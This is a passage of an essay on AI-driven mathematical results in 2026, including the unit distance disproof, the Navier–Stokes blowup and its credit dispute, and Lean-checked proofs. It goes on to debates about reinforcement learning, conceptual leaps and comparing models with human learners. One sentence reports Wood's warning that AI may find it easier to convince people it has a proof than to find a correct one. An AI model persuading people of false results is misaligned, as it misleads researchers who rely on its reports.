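The nine mathematicians also assess how original the proof is. Will Sawin explains that people had missed it because replacing Erdős's number system with another fixed one gives the same bound that Erdős had, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample but avoided systems of growing size, because they are hard to reason about and often don't work out. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample fairly quickly,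 but that nobody had any reason to assemble such a group. Arul Shankar is more impressed, and writes that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas".

Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. He guesses that the list would be fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 breakthrough on a related problem would have needed a longer one. He was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture, because a proof would probably have required a major new idea. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

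The proof mainly combines ideas from different fields. The closest thing to a new idea is letting the number systems grow in a problem about points in a plane, and even that had precedents elsewhere. People quickly improved on the result. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and that Sawin then raised it to 0.014. The best known upper bound is still n^(4/3).

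### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. They treat a fluid as continuous, not as made of molecules. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. A real fluid cannot do this, so a blowup would be a case where the equations fail to describe real fluids.

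In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. In its solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards, speeds up and stretches, while its energy stays finite. The official problem allows such a force. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that several terms in the equations have to grow without limit and still cancel so precisely that the force remains smooth.

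Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most researchers relied on computer simulations, but Martínez-Zoroa had introduced a method that didn't need them in his 2021 dissertation. He and Córdoba combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into a cascade that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but the combined force was not smooth. OpenAI's agents overcame that obstacle for Navier–Stokes. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

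The agents did more than recall a result, because the method's inventors had not reached this one. But the main idea came from published human work.

### Whose work was it?

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a blowup of the Euler equations under a smooth force. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about their progress and adopted the same method. He considers the choice suspicious because almost nobody else was trying that method. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, though he says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used them.

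OpenAI acknowledges that it started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later connected with the pair. It denies that its staff or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It says that it gave separate groups of agents every official version of the problem, with and without a force, and that its own Euler proof needs no force. It also says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

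Outsiders can't settle the dispute without access to the training data. The published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could explain why both teams used a similar method, especially since OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The dispute therefore matters more for deciding who deserves credit than for judging how original the proof was. It also leaves researchers wondering whether they can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work, which Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) calls a core question of trust. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, a blowup with no outside force.

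### A proof that nobody can read

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, while a standard formula gives about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error in counting the primes below x never grows much faster than the square root of x.

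Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different proof checkers. There is no readable version. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce one, but it passed 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

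The hypothesis is therefore proved, but nobody yet knows how original the proof is. It may combine known methods at enormous length, or the code may contain an important new idea. The mathematician Terence Tao had warned of a similar outcome in September. As eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises his scenario, a company's private search technically solves a problem but adds almost nothing to mathematics.

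### What long searches add

All these systems drew on far more than their parameters held after training. The unit distance proof came from a single run in which the model wrote a long chain of reasoning. Shankar, who read it, notes that the model tried a great many ideas, mostly for counterexamples, and became methodical once it found the right one. Bloom thinks models get their most surprising results by persevering with approaches a person might dismiss as a waste of time.

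OpenAI's search for the Navier–Stokes proof was much larger. About 10,000 agents worked at once, and they produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, as much text as our two-hour-a-day reader reads in 155 lifetimes. Across all the problems it attempted, OpenAI's system wrote about 300 billion tokens, about as many as the company used to train GPT-3. People also steered the search by moving agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, giving them the system's Euler proof, and using another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups.

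Smaller searches can also succeed. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 took a few hours and about thirty explorations to solve a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks.

A search like this partly makes up for frozen parameters, because a model can read its earlier failures in the prompt. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that carried partial results, objections and failed attempts through 15 rounds of work on the unit distance problem. The system used Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access and arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. However, the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, which Gowers considers an especially valuable hint. The rediscovery is less impressive if the prompt revealed this.

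Proof checkers make such long searches useful, since people could not read thousands of failed proofs. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line Lean translation of the unit distance proof that assumes only two earlier theorems. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. Without a checker, a false proof can be very persuasive. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and that a list of successes leaves out the times it was wrong.

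People still chose the problems, so none of this is quite the idle noticing that Patel had in mind. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, observes that the best autonomous results have come from giving models whole lists of problems and seeing which ones they solve. Cowen's joke has proved accurate in that models made new connections once people asked them to.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

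Reinforcement learning could also take a model beyond its training text, but researchers disagree about whether it creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The dispute largely goes back to a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*

They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, its pass@1 is 1 per cent and its pass@200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1, but with hundreds of attempts the base models did better and could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. *NeuReasoner* (2026) describes this view as "distribution sharpening", in which training concentrates probability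 on solutions that the base model could already produce.

Later experiments mostly support Yue's team. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved 23.5 per cent of them on average with one attempt, and all 29 within 64. But when the researchers continued training for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which they regard as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

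*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) uses a stricter test, because a base model may fail by running out of space for its answer. It counts an improvement as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. By this standard, reinforcement learning mainly helps models finish and answer reliably, and rarely lets them solve something new. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) studied one model on hard competition problems and attributes the model's improvement to a few decisions the base model would not make.

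Some evidence on the other side comes from inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. This shows that training changed how the model works, but the base model might still have been able to reach the same answers another way. Some replies to Yue's team, such as *ProRL*, argue that longer training expands what a model can solve.

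For long proofs, the distinction between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an existing one matters less. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It would need about 10³⁰ attempts to get all 100 right in a single run. If training raises its success rate to 99 per cent per step, more than a third of attempts will succeed. In practice only the trained model can produce the proof, even though the base model could already do each step.

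### Arguments that conceptual leaps are out of reach

Solving a stated problem is different from finding a new principle. In *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026), Zahavy argues that language models can draw conclusions from rules and find rules in data, but cannot perform the abduction that led Einstein to general relativity. Abduction means guessing an explanation that would make a puzzling fact unsurprising. Zahavy thinks Einstein did this by imagining how it would feel to fall, and that a model without a body or a simulated world cannot do the same.

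*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes two replies. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a different, largely deductive route. Farmer argues that some leaps consist of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, which does not require a body. The unit distance proof depended on a connection between fields, so at least this milder kind of leap seems possible for models.

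Balani and Panda agree that a body isn't necessary but still think models cannot make such leaps. Their example is Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. This assumption avoids the classical prediction that a hot object would radiate infinite energy at high frequencies. Balani and Panda argue that Planck could not have got it from data or existing theory, and that he adopted it because the alternative was intolerable. They say that a model with fixed parameters suffers no physical consequences for being wrong, so nothing forces it to abandon a rule.

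The history doesn't fit this argument well, because data played a much larger part than Balani and Panda allow. In October 1900 Planck found a formula that matched new measurements, and two months later he introduced fixed amounts of energy to justify it. It is also unclear why the consequences of an error have to be physical. When a checker rejects a proof, an agent has to change its approach to succeed, even though its parameters stay the same.

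The record in physics still supports the sceptics. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. It gives examples of AI discoveries in the first two categories but only a question mark for the third. The unit distance and Navier–Stokes proofs aren't examples of the third, because both answer an old question within existing mathematics. Together they refute the claim that models cannot make valuable new connections, but they leave open whether a model could come up with something like general relativity. After the results of 2026, it would be unwise to be very confident that none could. Gowers expects models to soon solve many problems that are hard to dismiss as easier than they looked.

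### Discoveries and errors from the same source

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) links a model's capacity for discovery to monofacts, facts that occur exactly once in its training data. The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the total number of statements. If 12 of the last 100 birds a birdwatcher saw were the only ones of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 12 per cent. Similarly, a high monofact rate suggests that many true statements are missing from the data. A model whose probabilities reflect this will often produce statements it has not read.

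Most possible new statements are false, but some are plausible enough to be worth testing. If the plausible statements that a model produces have a probability γ of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to errors among them is γ/(1 − γ). At a probability of one half, the model makes one error for every discovery, and at one tenth it makes nine. A model that makes discoveries must therefore also make mistakes. The theory puts the following upper limit on discovery:

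probability of a discovery ≤ β × (monofact rate + calibration error + sampling error)

Here β is the highest probability that any of these plausible statements is true, and calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right ones.

The researchers tested the theory by training two families of models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. They varied the monofact rate and counted how often the models produced results dated after their knowledge cutoffs. More monofacts consistently led to more discoveries, and differences in the variety of the training data did not explain this. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models' probabilities less accurate.

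The theory assumes a fixed set of possible statements, so it does not cover the invention of new concepts. It is more useful for explaining why so many of the discoveries have been in mathematics. Suppose a model produces 1,000 conjectured proofs and 100 are correct. A checker can reject the 900 failures for little more than the cost of the computing. If the model proposes 1,000 new materials, somebody has to make and test them. Physicists may have to wait years for an observation that tests a theory, as they did with Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight, which astronomers confirmed during an eclipse in 1919.

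## Arguments: what a fair comparison with people should hold equal

How much a prover has read doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, but people disagree about whether reading should count when they compare a model with a person. An imaginary case helps explain the disagreement. A patient arrives at a hospital confused and vomiting after a week on a high-protein diet. Her liver tests are normal, but her blood ammonia is dangerously high because of a rare inherited fault in one of the enzymes that turn ammonia into urea.

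Whether a language model or a doctor does better at a diagnosis depends on what the comparison holds equal. For example, both might correctly diagnose a urea cycle disorder. The model has processed hundreds of descriptions of the disease and names it at once. The doctor has never read about it and takes an hour longer, reasoning that the body makes ammonia when it breaks down protein, that a healthy liver converts the ammonia to urea, and that a step in that conversion must be failing.

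### Discounting for experience

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued in 2019 that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

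Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts learning, and experience is what it gains while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the training covered. Only information relevant to the task counts, so the formula includes only part of a model's thousands of lifetimes of reading. For our patient, the case reports would count a great deal, while novels and computer code would count for almost nothing.

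Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that program. They still show clearly that, in the diagnosis, the doctor learned far more from less. The model had met the answer many times, so its generalisation difficulty was close to zero, while the doctor reasoned from general physiology to an unknown disease.

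Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a related complaint in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He says models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever says models are a more extreme case of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

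Sutskever was describing the models of late 2025. A year later, the best models play unfamiliar ARC games about as efficiently as people, so "dramatically worse" no longer describes how they handle new material in a prompt. They still needed an enormous amount of text in training. Calling that text a prior doesn't reduce Chollet's discount, because his formula adds priors and experience together.

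The patient, however, has no reason to care how anyone learned to diagnose her. A model that recognises rare diseases can save lives or put specialists out of work even if it learned very inefficiently. Ability is the right measure for questions about such effects. ARC Prize accepts that automating most economically valuable work is a useful goal, but not that it measures intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a risk in both kinds of definition. One based on performance may be so loose that existing systems already meet it, while Chollet's may end up measuring aptitude for one type of puzzle.

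Learning efficiency affects what a system can do when circumstances change. If a new disease appears and doctors have described only ten cases, a learner that needs hundreds of descriptions will be of little use for months. Sutskever similarly suggests that poor generalisation may explain why models' economic effects lagged so far behind their test scores in 2025.

### What people start with

Counting only what people read may make them look like better learners than they are. Before a doctor first opens a textbook, evolution has shaped the doctor's brain, and years of seeing, touching and being ill have taught the doctor a lot about bodies. Teachers then select what is most worth knowing. A language model has to get whatever it can of all this from its training data.

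Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, suggests viewing evolution as a kind of pretraining. He compares it to meta-learning, in which a program learns how to learn. One popular method looks for starting parameters θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

L₁(φ₁) + L₂(φ₂) + L₃(φ₃) + …, where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

Each Lₜ is the error on one task, φₜ denotes the parameters after a single adjustment on that task, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The method therefore evaluates a starting point by how well a learner does after that adjustment. In Griffiths's comparison, evolution improves the starting point over many generations, and each lifetime corresponds to the adjustment on one task.

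Sutskever finds the evolutionary explanation convincing for vision, hearing and movement. He thinks he could already recognise cars well enough to drive at five, although he had spent most of his time at home. He also recalls reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever takes this as a hint that evolution supplies a sense of how well things are going, which people need to make decisions.

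Mathematics, programming and reading are harder to explain this way, because our distant ancestors did none of them. Saldaña Ulloa notes that the earliest scripts are only about 5,000 years old, or some 200 generations, which is far too recent for natural selection to have shaped an ability to read. Reading instead takes over a patch of visual cortex that evolved for other purposes and responds selectively to strings of letters only after a person learns to read. Sutskever concludes that people may learn such recent skills so reliably because they have a better learning method.

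His argument overlooks that people designed these skills. They kept the scripts and notations that pupils could learn and dropped many others. Griffiths cites research suggesting that even the structure of language comes partly from the limited time one person has to pass it on to another. A subject can therefore suit the human brain even if the brain did not evolve for it.

### What fits in a genome

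The size of the genome limits how much evolution can have passed on through genes. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes 2 bits:

3.1 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

The human genome's 775 megabytes are about a fifth of what the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 can store, and about 1/7,700 of the unpredictable detail in the model's training text. Even this figure overstates the relevant information, because comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves only around a tenth of the genome's letters, and many of those are for building livers and bones. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and only about half of these changes happened in the human lineage.

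If a brain has 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the whole genome has one bit for every 32,000 of them. The genome is therefore too small to list the strength of each synapse, the way a model's file lists each parameter, or to hold a library's worth of facts.

Evolution could still have given people a large advantage through a small genome. A short addition program can replace a million stored answers, and the program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the model. A very good learning rule and a brain layout that suits it might also take up little space. The length of the genome also doesn't show how much experience went into it. Natural selection acted on variants over an enormous number of lives, much as engineers may run thousands of training experiments to settle a single number, such as the size of each adjustment to the model.

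Given the genome argument, evolution more probably supplied people with a good way of learning than with facts. It would be fair to add inherited facts to what people have read, but a good way of learning is what Chollet wants to measure.

The doctor's advantage in the diagnosis came mostly from having a body, seeing earlier patients and learning from teachers. Evolution provided no knowledge of enzymes. Giving the model and the doctor the same written notes removes part of this advantage, because the doctor can no longer see how the patient walks or hear how she speaks. A test on written notes may be fair to the model, but it measures only part of what doctors do.

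### What the data gap means for linguistics

Linguists recently had a similar argument in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that publishes commentaries on its main articles. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued there that language models can inform theories of human language, and their article drew 25 commentaries.

*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), by Johan Bolhuis and colleagues, calls the models "useless for linguistics", partly because they need vast amounts of data, whereas infants can build sentence structures in their minds without hearing relevant examples. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), by Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell, argues that children learn from less data because they favour the kinds of rules that human languages have, a bias that models lack. On this account, models learn "impossible"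 languages, which break those rules, just as easily as real ones. Lupyan, in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), instead sees the models as evidence that learning a language from data by prediction works.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that Bowers and Mitchell have misread the evidence. In a 2024 study that Futrell and Mahowald co-wrote, every impossible variant of English was harder for the models than English. People aren't limited to possible languages either, since in a 2003 experiment they learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as the real one. Futrell and Mahowald think the biases a learner needs can be mild preferences, useful for many tasks, such as expecting related words to be close together. Strict rules specific to grammar may not be necessary, though they don't think models disprove inborn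 biases.

Another commentator, Philip Resnik, imagines aliens who learned to write by reading every text ever produced. He sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald would want to study the aliens anyway. A dolphin scientist could learn a lot about hunting from a shark, even though sharks find prey by sensing electricity and dolphins by listening for echoes.

How much the data gap matters depends on the claim. A model trained on trillions of words can show that prediction is enough to learn the layered structure of sentences. Testing whether a child could do so without an inborn grammar requires models trained on about as much language as a child encounters, and those still fall short of people on syntax. Futrell and Mahowald accept that a lasting failure with that much data would be informative. They also note that many of the models linguists study are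 small enough to train at home for about 36 cents of electricity, so the size of commercial models is not an objection to that research.

Claims about the brain require an agreed standard for a successful match with a model, as well as equal amounts of text. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) notes that researchers have no such standard because the stages by which the brain processes language are poorly understood. Training a model on exactly what one child heard would not solve that problem.

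### Libraries, markets and minds

Comparing a language model with an individual person may itself be a mistake. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues group models with libraries, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which help people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number. Similarly, somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, describes language models more as a new form of information retrieval than as minds.

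On this view, asking whether the model diagnoses better than the doctor is like asking whether a medical library does. The model's answer came from the clinicians who described earlier patients, so they deserve the credit. Only the doctor worked out something without having been told it. This is a good way to think about originality, but it doesn't settle whom the patient should consult.

Farrell and colleagues also predict that models will be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data. Farrell and Shalizi explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that training for good average performance trades accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones. But a disease that is rare in hospitals may be common in text, because doctors write up unusual patients much more readily than ordinary ones. For the same reason, a model might suggest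 the disease too often. A variant that no one has described would be a greater risk, especially since, as Farrell and Shalizi warn, a model may give no sign that a case is unfamiliar.

The classification fits less well when a model acts and solves new problems. Farrell and colleagues describe intelligent agents as able to perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models and design new goals. In 2025 they thought AI systems were very far from this, though they saw no reason in principle why one could never do it. Eighteen months later, GPT-6 Astra did most of this, at least inside the ARC games. People still chose the games and the mathematical problems, so designing new goals remains the clearest difference.

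Markets find prices for goods that nobody has sold before, so a model's ability to solve new problems does not by itself refute the comparison with markets. Farrell and colleagues expected models to reveal unnoticed connections across human knowledge, and the unit distance proof is a good example. Reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with the comparison, because some of what a model learns that way comes from its own attempts and not from any earlier writer. A model may also be both an agent and a means of passing on other people's knowledge, as a doctor is.

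### Short lives and small brains

Griffiths asks how the conditions people live under have shaped the way they think, rather than trying to equalise those conditions. He starts from three limits: people have little time, one brain each, and no way to copy its contents into somebody else's.

People have to learn quickly because their time is limited. Even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience, and anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. People also have limited computation, which encourages them to break problems into parts. Griffiths's example is the Rubik's cube, which a computer can solve from any position in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers take around 50, but their methods fit in a short booklet and have intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. He describes the computer as using a gigantic lookup table.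 In practice, programs combine smaller tables with a search, because the cube has about 43 quintillion positions, but no person could solve it that way either.

People need language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals because they cannot copy one brain into another. AI systems can copy what they have learned directly, so Griffiths expects that they might do without these, and that their intelligence would be of a different kind, though not necessarily lesser. He expects a machine to resemble people most if it faces all three limits, as a space probe does when it must explore by itself with little power and a slow radio link.

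The limits cannot fully explain human thought because, as Griffiths acknowledges, all animals share them, and other animals did not develop algebra or journals. His prediction about machines has also had mixed results. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could have run without conversation, yet they messaged each other constantly. This may be because models trained on human writing pick up habits that human limits produced, or because models have limits of their own, such as prompt length and the cost of computing.

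Andrej Karpathy sees a disadvantage in models' large capacity for memory. In remarks from July 2024 quoted by Willison (2024), he said that pretraining in effect requires models to memorise the internet, and that they do this much better than people, sometimes retaining a lot of detail after a single update. But he said that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data, so a model has to absorb many facts along with the reasoning. He expected models to get larger before they could get smaller, because developers would need large models to rewrite the data into a better form for teaching. He thought a small model trained on the rewritten data might reason very well but forget some chemistry.

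Later evidence partly supports Karpathy. Developers now train models on a great deal of model-written text. Bojie Li found that models of a given size have improved at reasoning but not at recalling obscure facts, which suggests that the two abilities are at least partly separable. The drawback of giving up the facts is that a model without the case reports would have to look up our patient's disease or work it out as the doctor did.

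Griffiths's limits are most useful for predicting what happens after the diagnosis. The doctor can tell colleagues about the patient and publish a case report, which a few hundred people may read. A health service can run a thousand copies of the model the same morning, and every copy will recognise the disease. If the model is wrong about the treatment, all thousand copies will probably make the same mistake, whereas a thousand doctors would make different mistakes and could correct each other.
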